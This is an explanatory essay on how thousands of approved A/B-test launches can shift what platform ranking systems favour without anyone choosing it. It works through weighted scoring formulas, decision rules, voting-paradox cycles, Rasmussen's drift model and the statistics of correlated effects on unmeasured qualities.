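# Aggregate drift in ranking systems changed by thousands of approved experiments

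## How platforms change a ranking through experiments

Social networks, search engines and video services hold far more material than any one person could look at, so they use software to choose what each user sees first. The companies behind these services change that software all the time, mostly in small steps, and they usually test each change on a random sample of users before releasing it to everyone. Aggregate drift is a shift in what the software favours in practice that results from many of these changes together, without anyone having chosen it in a single decision.

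### The ranking formula

In *How does News Feed predict what you want to see?*, Lada, Wang and Yan (2021), three managers at Facebook, described how its feed ranks posts. The system first collects the more than a thousand posts a user could see, and a lightweight model cuts these to about 500. Larger models then estimate how likely the user is to like each remaining post, comment on it and so on. The system combines these estimates into one score per post, sorts the posts by score, and applies some rules for variety so that the feed does not show one video after another. Meta's *Facebook Feed AI system*, updated in June 2026, lists much the same steps, and it includes scrolling past a post and opening the list of people who liked it among the behaviours the models now predict.

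The combining step is mostly simple arithmetic. On Instagram, which Meta also owns, the score is a weighted sum, as Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Baseline and Incremental*, explain:

score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + w₃p₃ + …

Each p is a prediction about this user and this post, such as the probability of a like. Each w is a weight that sets how much that prediction counts. The live formula also multiplies some groups of terms. One of China's largest short-video platforms scores its videos in a similar way, and its business goals determine the weights, according to *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026).

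Models learn to make predictions from records of what people did, but those records can't determine how many likes one comment is worth. Someone has to choose such weights, or pick a goal and have a tuning program search for weights that serve it. Instagram uses a tuning program, with a handful of top-level metrics as the goal.

Lada and colleagues use the example of a user named Juan, who is more likely to like a friend's running video than an article about the Milky Way, but more likely to comment on the article. Put some invented numbers on that, with a weight of 1 for a like, 2 for a comment and 5 for a share:

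| | Like | Comment | Share | Score (comment weight 2) | Score (comment weight 6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running video | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.34 | 0.42 |
| Milky Way article | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.45 |

With a comment weight of 2, the video scores 0.20 × 1 + 0.02 × 2 + 0.02 × 5 = 0.34 and the article scores 0.25, so Juan sees the video first. If the comment weight rises above 5, the order flips. At a weight of 6, the article scores 0.45 and the video 0.42. Juan is exactly as likely to like, comment or share as he was before. Only the comment weight has changed, and it has changed for everyone else's feed too. Doubling all three weights would have kept the order the same, because the order depends only on the ratios between them. Raising the comment weight therefore also lowers the relative weight of likes and shares.

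### From an idea to a release

Platforms frequently adjust such weights, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?* At Instagram, a team can also add or remove a term in the formula within hours, because doing so changes only the configuration and doesn't require training a new model.

One of the terms Chen and colleagues describe is based on Instagram's "See more" button, which users can tap to ask for more posts like a recommended one. A model predicts how likely a user is to tap it. The term was meant to give a recommended post a bonus only when this prediction is higher than the average for the recommended posts competing for a place in the same feed.

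A company tests an idea like this by running an A/B test. It shows the changed version to randomly chosen users and compares them with users who still see the current version, the baseline. Because the assignment is random, the groups should differ on average only in the version they see. The treatment effect on a metric is the average if every user had the new version minus the average if every user had the baseline. Analysts can't observe both at once, so they estimate the effect by subtracting the baseline group's average from the average of the group that saw the change.

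That estimate is always a bit off, because two random groups of people never behave exactly alike, even when they see the same thing. The standard error is the typical size of this error. For two groups of n users each, it equals σ√(2/n), where σ, the standard deviation, measures how much individual users differ from one another. Larsen, Stallrich and colleagues (2023), in *Statistical Challenges in Online Controlled Experiments*, give the example of an online shop whose visitors spend $1.25 on average, with a standard deviation of $6. With 147,456 visitors in each group, the standard error is about 2.2 cents. If visitors who see the new version spend 6 cents more, the difference is 2.7 standard errors. By the usual convention, anything beyond 1.96 is statistically significant. A gain of 3 cents would not be significant, although it might be real.

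If a difference is statistically significant at the 5% level, a change with no effect would produce a difference at least that large, in either direction, less than 5% of the time. This does not mean that the effect has a 95% chance of being real. Kohavi, Deng and Vermeer (2022), in *A/B Testing Intuition Busters*, found this mistake in books on A/B testing and in a testing software company's documentation.

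To have an 80% chance of detecting a true effect of size δ, a test needs roughly 16σ²/δ² users per group, so an effect half as large requires four times as many users. The shop needs its 147,456 visitors per group to detect a 5% change in spending. A 0.02% change would be worth $10 million a year to a company with $50 billion in revenue, but to detect a change that small, the shop would need 9.2 billion visitors per group, more than the world's population.

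When the test ends, the results go to a launch review. A launch is the release of a tested change to all users. Larsen and colleagues write that a company may compute hundreds or even thousands of metrics for one test, many of them only for finding bugs. The most important are target metrics, which a change must improve to launch, and guardrail metrics, which it must not visibly harm, such as the app's crash rate.

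A decision rule turns these results into a yes or a no. *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* (Chou, Gray and colleagues, 2025) describes several in use. The simplest is to launch whichever version has the largest effect on the main business metric. Others require statistical significance, add guardrails, or replace a slow metric such as long-term retention with a quicker stand-in. Using 123 past tests at Netflix, Chou and colleagues estimated that a different rule would have raised the total gain on the company's main metric by 33%, and Netflix adopted that rule.

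Spotify's *Beyond Winning* describes a fairly strict rule in which at least one success metric must improve significantly and no metric, guardrails included, may show signs of getting worse. Meta's practice is looser. It launched the "See more" term because the term raised a measure of users' interest in recommended posts by 0.63%, even though it cut the time people spent in the feed by 0.118%. Meta approved another term in the same set because users saw 0.665% more posts, though the number of visits stayed flat. Chen and colleagues say openly that Instagram approves each term based on the metric it was designed to move.

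Platforms differ in who approves changes. At Google, experienced engineers and search analysts review the data for every proposed change, along with legal and privacy experts, according to the company's *Improving Search with rigorous testing*. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026), which summarizes a workshop with experts from 15 online platforms, reports that measured effects are one of several inputs to a launch decision, along with judgments about benefits and drawbacks that the metrics don't capture.

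After approval, engineers switch the change on for everyone, and it becomes part of the baseline. Suppose the comment weight of 6 from Juan's feed launches on a Monday. On Tuesday, another team tests raising the share weight from 5 to 7, comparing the weights 1, 6 and 7 with 1, 6 and 5. No users still have the original weights of 1, 2 and 5 unless the company has kept some on the old version as a comparison group, called a holdout. Companies sometimes re-examine individual launches. Instagram later did this for all six terms in the study by Chen and colleagues, using experiments that strengthen a live term or remove it. These tests also start from the current formula.

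### How many tests, how long, and how large the effects

Sigerson and colleagues estimate that platforms with more than 10 million monthly users run from 10,000 to over 100,000 experiments a year. They cite published figures of more than 25,000 for Booking.com, about 100,000 for Microsoft and "hundreds of thousands" for Meta. These totals cover all kinds of product changes, and the share that involves rankings is unknown.

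Most tests are short. The workshop's range was three days to three months, and an earlier survey of 13 organizations found that most experiments lasted two weeks or less. A social network can sometimes run a test in under a week, while a travel site has to wait longer for people to book. Sigerson and colleagues' standard case is a company that judges a change to its ranking algorithm on seven days of data but wants to know how many people will be using the product daily six months later.

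With so many tests, even a large platform runs short of users. At Spotify, more than 58 teams ran 520 experiments in one year on the mobile app's home screen alone. If each lasted two weeks, about 20 would run at once, and if each user could be in only one, each test would have 5% of the users to divide between its groups. Platforms therefore let tests overlap, and Larsen and colleagues note that one user may be in hundreds at a time. Search Engine Land's *Inside Google's secret search systems* describes a list of nearly 1,200 Google experiments, more than 800 of them active in June 2025.

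Overlap between tests does limited damage to the results because each test assigns its users independently of the others. Both groups in a test therefore contain about the same mix of people from every other test, so the effects of those other changes largely cancel out when the groups are compared. The test measures the effect of one change, averaged over whatever else the company was testing at the time.

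Most ideas that platforms test fail. Kohavi and colleagues collected success rates of 33% at Microsoft, 15% at its search engine Bing, 10% at Booking.com, Netflix and Google Ads, and 8% for search at Airbnb, but they warn that companies may count success differently. In the two parts of Spotify that run about 80% of its experiments, about 12% of tests produce a winner. The share of changes that launch can be higher than the share that win, because Spotify may also release infrastructure work that has no measurable effect.

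Google reports that it made 4,781 changes to Search in 2023, about thirteen a day, and ran 16,871 experiments on live traffic. That is 28 launches for every 100 live experiments, though the figures do not match each launch to a single experiment. Google also advertises a total of more than 700,000 experiments for that year, which must include assessments by outside raters. According to Search Engine Land's *Google launched more than 1,600 new changes in search last year*, an earlier year had 1,653 launches and 9,800 live experiments, so launches have grown faster than live experiments.

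A low success rate also makes the winners less trustworthy. If 100 of 1,000 ideas really help, a test that catches 80% of true effects will find 80 of them. Another 22 or 23 of the 900 useless ideas (2.5%) will show a significant gain by luck. Around 22% of the apparent successes are then flukes, the same figure Kohavi and colleagues give for companies where one idea in ten works.

Most successful changes produce tiny gains, though an occasional one is large, like the test of an ad display that brought Bing an extra $100 million in US revenue. Where Meta approved new Instagram ranking terms based on sessions, meaning separate visits to the app, the gains that Chen and colleagues list run from about 0.03% to 0.08%, or three to eight additional visits in every ten thousand. Meta chose which launches to publish, so the average test probably moves sessions by less. Measuring such small gains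 takes a great many users. When Chen and colleagues later re-tested six terms with 3% of traffic in each group, a week of data gave a standard error on sessions of about 0.01%, so a gain of 0.03% would be only three standard errors from zero.

A ranking change can affect the behaviour it most directly targets much more than the headline metric. One of the re-tested terms favours posts that a user is more likely than usual for them to share outside Instagram. Adding it to a formula that already rewarded such shares raised visits by 0.041% and the shares by 21%.

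## What aggregate drift is, and the argument that it should not happen

A single launch can change what a feed favours far more than you would expect from its headline metric. People use the phrase "what the system optimizes" to mean three different things, so it needs some care in a discussion of what thousands of such launches do together.

The stated goal is the purpose a company gives for its ranking. It may be a sentence about showing people the posts they care about most, or something more exact, like the handful of top-level metrics that Instagram gives its tuning program. The written formula, which an engineer can read in a file, is the list of predictions and weights that produces the score. The effective objective is the set of trade-offs the ranking makes in practice, meaning how much of one quality it gives up to get more of another.

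Suppose an angry tone makes a post 3 percentage points more likely to get a comment and 4 points less likely to get a like. With a weight of 1 for likes and 2 for comments, the tone adds 0.03 × 2 − 0.04 × 1 = 0.02 to the post's score. If the comment weight rises to 6, the tone adds 0.14, seven times as much. Angry posts gain this larger advantage even though the formula has no term for anger and the stated goal hasn't changed.

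The formula and the effective objective can also change independently. Doubling every weight changes only the formula. Retraining the model that predicts comments can reorder the whole feed, even though the weights stay the same. To find the effective objective, someone therefore has to look at which posts the system ranks highest, not just read the formula.

### Drift and its neighbours

Aggregate drift is a change in the effective objective that results from many launches and that no one chose in any single decision. A rise in total comments isn't drift if it comes from having more users and the ranking still makes the same trade-offs. A single launch with a large unforeseen side effect isn't drift either, because reviewers can find that launch and reverse it.

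A deliberate change of goal is not aggregate drift either. If executives decide that the feed should favour video, and engineers carry this out in 200 launches over two years, the total change is planned. The evidence for a plan is a meeting at which someone reviewed the total change and approved it. Real cases can be mixed, because a planned move toward comments may cause an unplanned move toward anger. The definition doesn't require the change to be bad, and a feed could drift toward something its users like better.

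Drift is easy to confuse with Goodhart's law, the adage that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". The British economist Charles Goodhart made the original point about monetary policy in 1975. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) gives it a mathematical form, treating the measure as the true goal plus a discrepancy. The paper examines whether, among the options that score highest on the measure, a higher score still goes with more of the goal.

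Whether pursuing a measure advances the goal depends on how common extreme discrepancies between the two are. If they are rare compared with extreme amounts of the goal, a very high score usually belongs to a very good option, and pursuing the measure still helps. This is the benign case in *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025). As extreme discrepancies become more common, the top scores increasingly reflect the discrepancy. Pushing the measure further then becomes either useless or harmful, which El-Mhamdi and Hoang call the weak and strong forms of Goodhart's law. In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) dropped the earlier assumption that the goal and the discrepancy were independent. They found that the nature of the effect stays the same when extremes of both are rare.

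*Embedded Agency* (2019) explains four reasons a measure can fail in this way, which Manheim and Garrabrant had identified the year before: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. A basketball club that drafts players on height alone has the regressional problem, because height only partly predicts skill and the tallest players will tend to disappoint. In the extremal kind, strong optimization pushes a system out of the range where the measure and the goal were correlated. Weak optimization may give no warning of this, which matters for a company that moves a metric a few hundredths of a percent at a time.

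Goodhart's law describes the gap between a measure and a goal, which can affect a single decision. Aggregate drift comes from many decisions added together, and it can happen even when every metric is a good measure. The two often occur together because a thousand launches that each raise the same metric can raise it much more than one launch could.

Aggregate drift is different from what machine-learning engineers call data drift, in which the data a model receives change after its training, for example because users start writing in slang that was absent from the training data. Data drift can happen even when the company launches nothing, whereas aggregate drift comes from the company's own changes and could occur even if users and their posts stayed the same.

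### The reassuring argument

Most people who run experiments would expect the combined effect of their launches to be good. In 2011 a web developer who blogs as jefftk praised A/B tests in *Design Testing* because "a successful result means a better version of our site". If one successful test makes the site better, a thousand should make it much better. This argument has five premises.

1. *Measured gains are real.* The estimates have to be right on average for the changes that launch, and it isn't enough that they are right on average for everything teams test. A company that picks the best-looking results also picks some lucky ones.

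2. *Qualities nobody targets stay level on average.* For this to hold, the choice of launches must not favour changes that push such a quality in one direction. Say 400 launches each move the number of angry comments by 0.05%. If up and down are equally likely, the moves mostly cancel, and the typical total is 0.05% × √400 = 1%. If 60% of the launches push up and 40% push down, the expected total is a 4% rise, and if all of them push up it is about 20%.

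3. *Undetected losses are negligible.* Guardrail metrics stop only the harm that a test can make visible. Each loss that slips through may be tiny, but the premise needs all of them together to be small compared with the gains.

4. *Effects add.* If a company tested its changes strictly one after another, each against the version the last launch had left, the steps would add up to the total by simple arithmetic. Platforms test many changes at once, however, and then the sum is right only if the interactions are small or cancel out.

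5. *Effects persist at full scale.* Whatever a sample of users did for a week or two, everyone has to keep doing for years. The people who write the posts also have to carry on as before once the new version reaches their whole audience.

The conclusion is that a sum of approved improvements is an improvement.

Even strict one-at-a-time testing can miss the best option. Cook, a mathematician who blogs about statistics, gives the example of a website that needs a picture of a vehicle. The owner tests a red truck against a blue truck, and blue wins. The blue truck then beats a blue car. Customers might have liked a red car best of all, but the owner never tested one. Each step was still a real improvement, so the owner only missed something better, which is a much milder failure than ending up worse off.

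The five premises are factual claims, and whether they hold could differ between companies, metrics and years. The argument also has a gap that better measurement cannot close, because it holds only if "improvement" means the same thing at every approval.

### Three approved steps to a worse product

Imagine a platform that tracks comments, shares and visits, each on a scale of its own, and launches any change that improves at least two of the three. Its tests have no error. Effects add exactly and last forever, and nothing else about the product matters. All five premises are true. The platform makes three launches:

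| Version | Comments | Shares | Visits | What improved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 2 | 3 | |
| After launch 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 | comments, shares |
| After launch 2 | 3 | 1 | 2 | comments, visits |
| After launch 3 | 0.9 | 1.9 | 2.9 | shares, visits |

Every launch passes, but all three metrics end 0.1 lower than they started. The platform would have rejected a direct change from the first version to the last, because no metric improves. It can also approve the same three changes repeatedly. After ten rounds, or thirty approved launches, the metrics are 0, 1 and 2.

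This is possible because a different pair of metrics determines each decision. *Complexities of Majority Voting* points out that an election with more than two options, or more than one issue, can have several different majorities. Cook, in *A/B testing and a voting paradox*, shows the same thing with three equally large groups of customers. The first group prefers X to Y to Z, the second Y to Z to X, and the third Z to X to Y. X then beats Y by two to one, Y beats Z by two to one, and Z beats X by two to one, a cycle political theorists call Condorcet's paradox. Whichever option the company leaves for the final test wins, and the large margins make the result look much more reliable than it is.

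In Cook's example the company loses nothing, because none of the three options is better than the others. In the metrics example the company can end up worse off. Moving from (3, 1, 2) back to the starting point of (1, 2, 3) would improve two of the three metrics, so a final version slightly worse than the starting point on all three could still be approved.

The example doesn't depend on the size of the losses in the table. Any sensible reviewer would notice visits falling from 3 to 1, but if every change were 100 times smaller, each launch would still improve two metrics and all three metrics would still end up lower. A rule that no metric may ever fall would prevent this. Spotify's rule comes close to that, and with perfect measurement no metric could end up below its starting point. Meta's practice, as with the "See more" term, leaves more room for metrics to fall.

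### One score, or several

A less drastic remedy is to fix the exchange rates between the metrics, meaning how much of one the company will give up for a unit of another. Give comments, shares and visits the positive weights a, b and c, add them up into one score, and launch only what raises the score. The three launches change it by

a + b − 2c, then a − 2b + c, then −2.1a + 0.9b + 0.9c.

These sum to −0.1(a + b + c), which is negative for any positive weights. At least one of the three launches must therefore lower the score and fail the review. With equal weights, none of them passes, because the score stays at 6 after the first two and drops to 5.7 after the last. More generally, a score that rises at every launch can't end lower than it started.

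A fixed score protects only the qualities it includes. A company that launches whatever most improves its main business metric also has a fixed score, with a weight of zero on everything else. Its launches can't bring that metric back to where it started, but they can raise or lower the other qualities by any amount.

The protection also disappears if each team has exchange rates of its own. Suppose the conversation team counts comments and shares double, the creator team counts comments and visits double, and the growth team counts shares and visits double. Each team proposes one of the three launches and judges it by its own score:

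| Version | Conversation team's score | Creator team's score | Growth team's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 9 | 10 | 11 |
| After the conversation team's launch | 11 | 9 | 10 |
| After the creator team's launch | 10 | 11 | 9 |
| After the growth team's launch | 8.5 | 9.5 | 10.5 |

Each team can report a gain from its own launch (2, 2 and 1.5 points), but by its own standards each ends the year half a point below where it started. None of the teams has made an error. They care about the same three metrics and disagree only about how many visits a comment is worth.

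Two teams that weigh two metrics differently can together make both metrics worse. If one team counts comments double, it will accept a loss of 1.5 shares for a gain of 1 comment, because 2 − 1.5 is positive. A team that counts shares double will accept a loss of 1.5 comments for a gain of 1 share. After both trades, the platform has lost half a comment and half a share. A single team can produce the same result if it changes its exchange rates between the metrics from one quarter to the next.

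Companies rarely publish the exchange rates their teams use, so it is hard to know how often this happens. Meta's term-by-term approvals at Instagram make it possible, since one launch could give up time for interest and another could do the opposite. Shared guardrail metrics limit how far such trades can go.

### Kahn's small decisions

Economists and safety researchers described problems like these long before platforms ran A/B tests. In "The Tyranny of Small Decisions" (1966), the Cornell economist Alfred Kahn wrote about how Ithaca, New York, lost its passenger trains. In the 1950s the train was the only reliable way to reach Ithaca in all weather, but it was slow and uncomfortable, so people drove, flew or took the bus when they could. The railway earned too little and closed the line in May 1959, to commuters' dismay. Futility Closet's *A Closed Road* (2016) retells the story and reprints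 Kahn's central passages.

Each traveller had only decided how to make one trip at a time. Nobody had asked them what they would pay to have a train available the next time it snowed, and Kahn thought they would have pledged more than they spent on tickets. More generally, if a hundred consumers each choose a small x, the market may produce a large X, the sum of their choices, which the same people might have rejected if asked to vote on it. Kahn wrote that a consumer can then be "victimized by the narrowness of the contexts in which he exercises his sovereignty".

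A launch review is narrow in the same way. Reviewers compare one change with the current baseline over a week or two, and nobody presents them with the last 500 launches as a single proposal. But Kahn's travellers were strangers, and none of them could have saved the line alone, while a platform is one company with authority over all its launches and could review their combined effect. Kahn's story also ends with the railway's decision to close the line, whereas drift involves no single large decision.

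In *Environmental Degradation and the Tyranny of Small Decisions*, the ecologist Odum (1982) extended the idea to cases where the large decision never comes up. Between 1950 and 1970, almost half of the marshland along the coasts of Connecticut and Massachusetts disappeared. No one planned this loss, which happened as hundreds of owners and officials converted hundreds of small tracts. Odum thought the public would probably have voted to keep the marshes, although that is a guess. The Florida Everglades were damaged in the same way by canals, roads, retirement villages and wells for Miami, added one at a time. Odum wrote that in such cases "the central question is never addressed directly", which is very close to the definition of aggregate drift.

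The main difference is that a launch is easier to undo than the draining of a marsh, because a platform can often switch the launch off, at least until later launches come to depend on it.

### Rasmussen's moving boundary

Kahn and Odum explain how an overall result can arise without anyone choosing it. They say less about why thousands of small decisions by different people would push in the same direction. *Risk management in a dynamic society* (Rasmussen, 1997) proposed a mechanism for this, based on decades of research into industrial risk at Denmark's Risø National Laboratory.

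In Rasmussen's model, workers have a good deal of freedom in how they do a job, within three boundaries: economic failure of the firm, unacceptable workload, and unsafe work. People keep trying small variations, which Rasmussen compares to the "Brownian movements" of gas molecules. These variations alone would have no consistent direction, but managers press for lower costs and workers discover what takes less effort. Both pressures move practice away from the first two boundaries and toward the third. A safety campaign can counter these pressures, but only while it continues.

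Rasmussen's main example is the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, which capsized outside the Belgian port of Zeebrugge in 1987. Rasmussen traced the accident to many earlier choices in different companies and departments. A shipyard had added heavy equipment, truck companies routinely overloaded their vehicles, and the ferry carried too many passengers. The operator had also transferred the ship to Zeebrugge and put its crew under time pressure. Each decision maker was trying to save money or time in their own area, and none could see how many of the other safety margins were already gone. Because the ship had several defences, breaking one of them had no visible effect.

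Ranking experiments resemble this. Most ideas that teams test are small variations, and the decision rule supplies the pressure by keeping those that raise a target metric and discarding the rest. This is the difference between the 1% and the 20% in the example of angry comments. Guardrail metrics resemble marked boundaries. Rasmussen also observed that the criteria people work by are often implicit in local practice and hard to state, and the same is true of an effective objective.

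The evidence for the model is weaker than its influence might suggest. Rasmussen relied on court reports from disasters such as Bhopal, Chernobyl and Zeebrugge, which leave out organizations that faced the same pressure and stayed safe. A later simulation, *Modeling Rasmussen's Dynamic Modeling Problem*, reproduces the behaviour he described. This supports his reasoning about the mechanism but can't establish how common it is.

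The comparison also fails in places. Ferry crews and truck companies changed their habits informally, often against written rules, whereas every launch at a platform goes through a review and leaves a record. More importantly, a ship pushed past its physical limit capsizes, and an investigation follows. A feed has no comparable limit, so its effective objective can move a long way over several years without any single event that would make the company add up the effects of its launches.

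## How choosing launches on one metric moves other qualities

If changes that raise the target metric also tend to move another quality in one direction, even slightly, choosing launches by that metric can shift the other quality without any team working on it. A simple model shows roughly how quickly these shifts add up.

### The average effect of one launch

Let T be the target metric, such as comments, and Q an unwatched quality, such as the share of posts that users would call worth their time. Every change that a team tests has a true effect on each. Suppose that, across all tested changes, both kinds of effect follow a bell curve centred at zero. The standard deviations sT and sQ are the typical sizes of the effects on T and Q. The correlation r, which runs from −1 to 1, measures how closely the two effects go together. If r is negative, changes that raise T tend to lower Q.

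The available data fit a distribution of effects centred at zero fairly well. In *Optimizing Returns from Experimentation Programs*, Sudijono, Ejdemyr and colleagues (2024) fitted curves to three groups of experiments at Netflix and found effects clustered around zero, with a wide spread on both sides. In *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments*, Tripuraneni, Richardson and colleagues (2023) at Google analysed 307 tests of a large recommendation system and found that the average effect on each metric was at most a tenth of its standard deviation.

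Let e be the standard error of the estimated effect on T, and suppose the company launches every change with a positive estimate. Sudijono and colleagues show that if effects centre on zero and launches cost nothing, no other rule has a higher expected total gain in T.

The effect on Q follows in two steps. The first is a formula from Cunningham (2023), in *Experiment Interpretation and Extrapolation*, for the best guess about one metric given an estimate for another:

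expected effect on Q = r × (sQ / sT) × [sT² / (sT² + e²)] × estimated effect on T

The part in square brackets is the share of the variation in the estimates that comes from real effects. If e equals sT, this share is one half, so on average half of an estimated gain is luck. Multiplying by r × (sQ / sT) converts the expected true gain in T into an expected effect on Q. If r = −0.2 and sT, sQ and e all equal 0.05%, a change with an estimated gain of 0.1% in T has an expected true gain of 0.05% and an expected effect on Q of −0.01%.

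The second step is to find the average estimate among the changes that launch. The estimates have a standard deviation of √(sT² + e²), and the average of the upper half of a bell curve lies 0.798 standard deviations above its centre (exactly √(2/π)). Putting that average into the first formula gives:

mean effect on Q per launch = 0.798 × r × sQ × sT / √(sT² + e²)

Q moves faster if changes have bigger effects on it, and the sign of r sets the direction. The ratio sT / √(sT² + e²) is the correlation between the estimated and true effects on T, so it measures how well the tests identify real gains. When the errors are very large, the ratio is close to zero, and the company is launching changes almost at random, which doesn't push Q in either direction.

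Chou and colleagues arrived at the same expression with a more hopeful purpose. Companies that decide launches on a quick stand-in, known as a proxy metric, call the outcome they really want the north star. Chou and colleagues wanted to know how much a company gains on the north star, in total, if it launches whatever raises the proxy. They found that the expected return per test is proportional to

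Λ₁₂ / √(Λ₂₂ + 2Ω₂₂/M)

Here Λ₁₂ is the covariance between the true effects on the two metrics (r × sQ × sT in the notation above), and Λ₂₂ is the variance of the true effects on the proxy (sT²). The last term is e², the squared standard error with M users in each group. Adding this up over all tests gives the cumulative return. Chou and colleagues count per test rather than per launch, and half of the tests end without a launch, so their constant is half as large. The mathematics is the same whether the second metric is the outcome a company cares about most or one it has never looked at.

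### Steady movement and random movement

If sQ = 0.05%, r = −0.2 and e = sT, the average launch changes Q by 0.798 × (−0.2) × 0.05% × 0.707, or about −0.0056%. This is too small to notice in a single test. An individual launch typically moves Q by about 0.05% up or down, nine times the average effect. A formula in Tripuraneni and colleagues implies that about 54.5% of launches lower Q and the rest raise it.

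As with the angry comments earlier, the random part of the total grows only with the square root of the number of launches, N, while the average effect grows with N itself:

| Launches | Expected change in Q | Typical random part | Chance that Q rises anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | −0.06% | 0.16% | 36% |
| 80 | −0.45% | 0.44% | 15% |
| 300 | −1.7% | 0.9% | 2% |
| 1,000 | −5.6% | 1.6% | 0.02% |

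After ten launches, the random part of the change in Q is much larger than the directional part. The directional part overtakes it after about 80 launches. Google reported thirteen launches a day for Search in 2023, so if its launches were like those in the example, this would take about six days. After 1,000 launches, Q has almost certainly fallen.

The table adds percentages, but they actually compound, so the last expected loss should be 5.5% instead of 5.6%. Compounding matters more when the individual effects are larger. *Family Learning* (2017), a paper on measuring small effects in A/B tests, gives the example of 200 changes that each raise engagement by 0.2%. Together they raise it by about 50%, whereas adding them would give 40%.

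The model leaves out another possible source of drift: the changes teams test may raise or lower Q on average, even before any are selected for launch. An average effect of a tenth of a standard deviation, the upper limit in the Google data, would be 0.005% per launch in this example, or 5% over 1,000 launches. Depending on its direction, that could nearly double the loss or nearly cancel it, and with 307 tests it would be hard to distinguish such an average from zero.

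The bell curves are also a simplification, since real effects include more extreme values. Chou (2026), in *Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star*, repeated a related analysis with much heavier tails and reached the same general conclusions.

### Why better tests don't help

Measuring T more accurately increases the average loss in Q. If the company could measure T without error, the ratio in the formula would rise from 0.707 to 1, and the average loss per launch would rise from 0.0056% to 0.0080%. The company would be better at picking changes that really raise T, and those changes tend to lower Q.

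Chou found something similar in simulations of changes that have no effect on the north star metric. A company that decides on the proxy alone launches more of these changes as its tests get larger, unless the true effects on the two metrics are perfectly correlated. With unlimited users it would launch half of them, because half raise the proxy and the tests would detect every increase.

A stricter threshold doesn't solve the problem either. If the company launches a change only when its estimated gain in T exceeds 1.96 standard errors, about 8% of tests in the example lead to a launch, instead of half. The changes that pass have larger real effects on T, so the average loss in Q per launch rises to 0.013%, and the expected total loss exceeds the typical random variation in that total after only 15 launches. The loss per test falls from 0.0028% to 0.0011% because far fewer changes launch.

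But the total gain in T falls by the same proportion. For any rule that looks only at the estimate for T, the expected change in Q for each unit of real gain in T is r × sQ / sT, which does not depend on the standard error or the threshold. If sT is also 0.05%, each 1% gain in T comes with a 0.2% loss in Q. A thousand launches under the original rule would raise T by about 28% and lower Q by 5.6%. Many companies would accept that trade if someone proposed it, but in this model it became part of the ranking's effective objective without anyone choosing it. To change this ratio, the company has to let Q influence the decision or test different kinds of changes.

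Companies also have a reason to choose target metrics that make the ratio sT / √(sT² + e²) large, because a metric that rarely shows a significant effect is of little use for decisions. Such metrics may not be the ones that best reflect what the company wants. Tripuraneni and colleagues examined three candidate metrics, one of which moved significantly in 37% of tests and another in only 6%. They scored each metric by how often it and the long-term outcome moved significantly in the same direction, minus how often they moved significantly in opposite directions. The metric that moved in 6% of tests scored 0.61 out of a possible 1, while the one that moved in 37% scored 0.22.

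### Correlation across users and across changes

The r in the formula is a correlation across changes. It can be very different from the correlation across users, which is much easier to look up. People who click a lot on a video service probably also stay subscribed longer, because enthusiasts tend to do both, but a change that makes people click more won't necessarily keep them subscribed. *Learning the Covariance of Treatment Effects Across Many Weak Experiments* (Bibaut, Chou and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of clickbait. Across users, clicks may go together with conversions, such as sign-ups or purchases, while changes that make content more like clickbait raise clicks and reduce conversions.

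Animal breeders have long dealt with this distinction. Selecting dairy cows for milk yield has tended to lower their fertility, which breeders call a correlated response to selection. In 1983 the biologists Russell Lande and Stevan Arnold published a general method for separating direct selection on a trait from indirect selection through other traits. The response in an unselected trait depends on its genetic correlation with the selected one, not on the correlation a farmer sees across the herd, where well-fed cows may both give more milk and conceive more easily. The standard constant for breeding from the best half of the animals is also 0.80. The comparison becomes less exact over time, because continued selection uses up genetic variation, whereas a platform's teams can keep inventing new kinds of changes.

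An obvious way to find r is to collect past experiments and plot each one's estimated effect on T against its estimated effect on Q. Unfortunately, both estimates come from the same people. If chance puts a few more enthusiasts in the group that sees the new version, that group will have more clicks and better retention, whatever the change does. The errors in the two estimates are therefore correlated, and the plot shows a mixture:

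covariance of estimated effects = covariance of true effects + covariance of errors

Cunningham demonstrates this with 20 simulated A/A tests, in which both groups see the same version and every true effect is zero. The two metrics correlate at 0.8 across users. Regressing one metric's estimated effects on the other's reliably gives a statistically significant slope of around 0.8, even with a million users.

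Shared error can also reverse the sign of the estimated correlation. Tripuraneni and colleagues report error correlations of about 0.6 between many possible proxies and their long-term outcome. If the error correlation in the running example is 0.6, and the errors in the estimates for Q are as large as the true effects on Q, the estimated effects on T and Q have a correlation of (−0.2 + 0.6) / 2 = +0.2, while the true effects have a correlation of −0.2. An analyst who plotted the estimates would conclude that Q improves when T does.

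A running total of launch results goes wrong in the same way. If the company adds up the estimated effects on Q of its 1,000 launches, it should expect to find a gain of about 11%, even though Q has fallen by 5.6%. Many of the changes launched partly because of a lucky draw of users, and the same luck raised the estimates for Q. The winner's curse therefore affects even a metric that played no part in the decision. As Chou and colleagues point out, running more experiments of the same size makes the estimate more precise but doesn't remove the bias.

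### How analysts estimate the true correlation

Bibaut and colleagues suggest subtracting the shared error from the covariance of the estimates. This error comes from ordinary differences between users, so a company can measure it very precisely on its whole user base and scale it to the size of the experiments. The subtraction works if users vary in about the same way in every experiment. Another of their methods drops that assumption by comparing each user's result on one metric only with the estimated effect among all other users, so that no user's random variation affects both sides of the comparison. With millions of users per experiment, this method can require too much computation. Bibaut and colleagues also adapt a technique from economics that is more precise than subtraction but can be badly wrong if changes affect the main outcome in ways the proxy metrics don't measure.

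Splitting the users is easier to explain. An analyst randomly divides the participants in each experiment into two halves, then estimates the effect on T from one half and the effect on Q from the other. The errors in the two estimates are unrelated because each half contains different people. Coey and Cunningham (2019), in *Improving Treatment Effect Estimators Through Experiment Splitting*, used splitting to learn how an estimate for one metric can improve the estimate for another. Tripuraneni and colleagues instead fitted a two-layer statistical model, with one layer for how the true effects vary between experiments and one for the known size of the errors in each.

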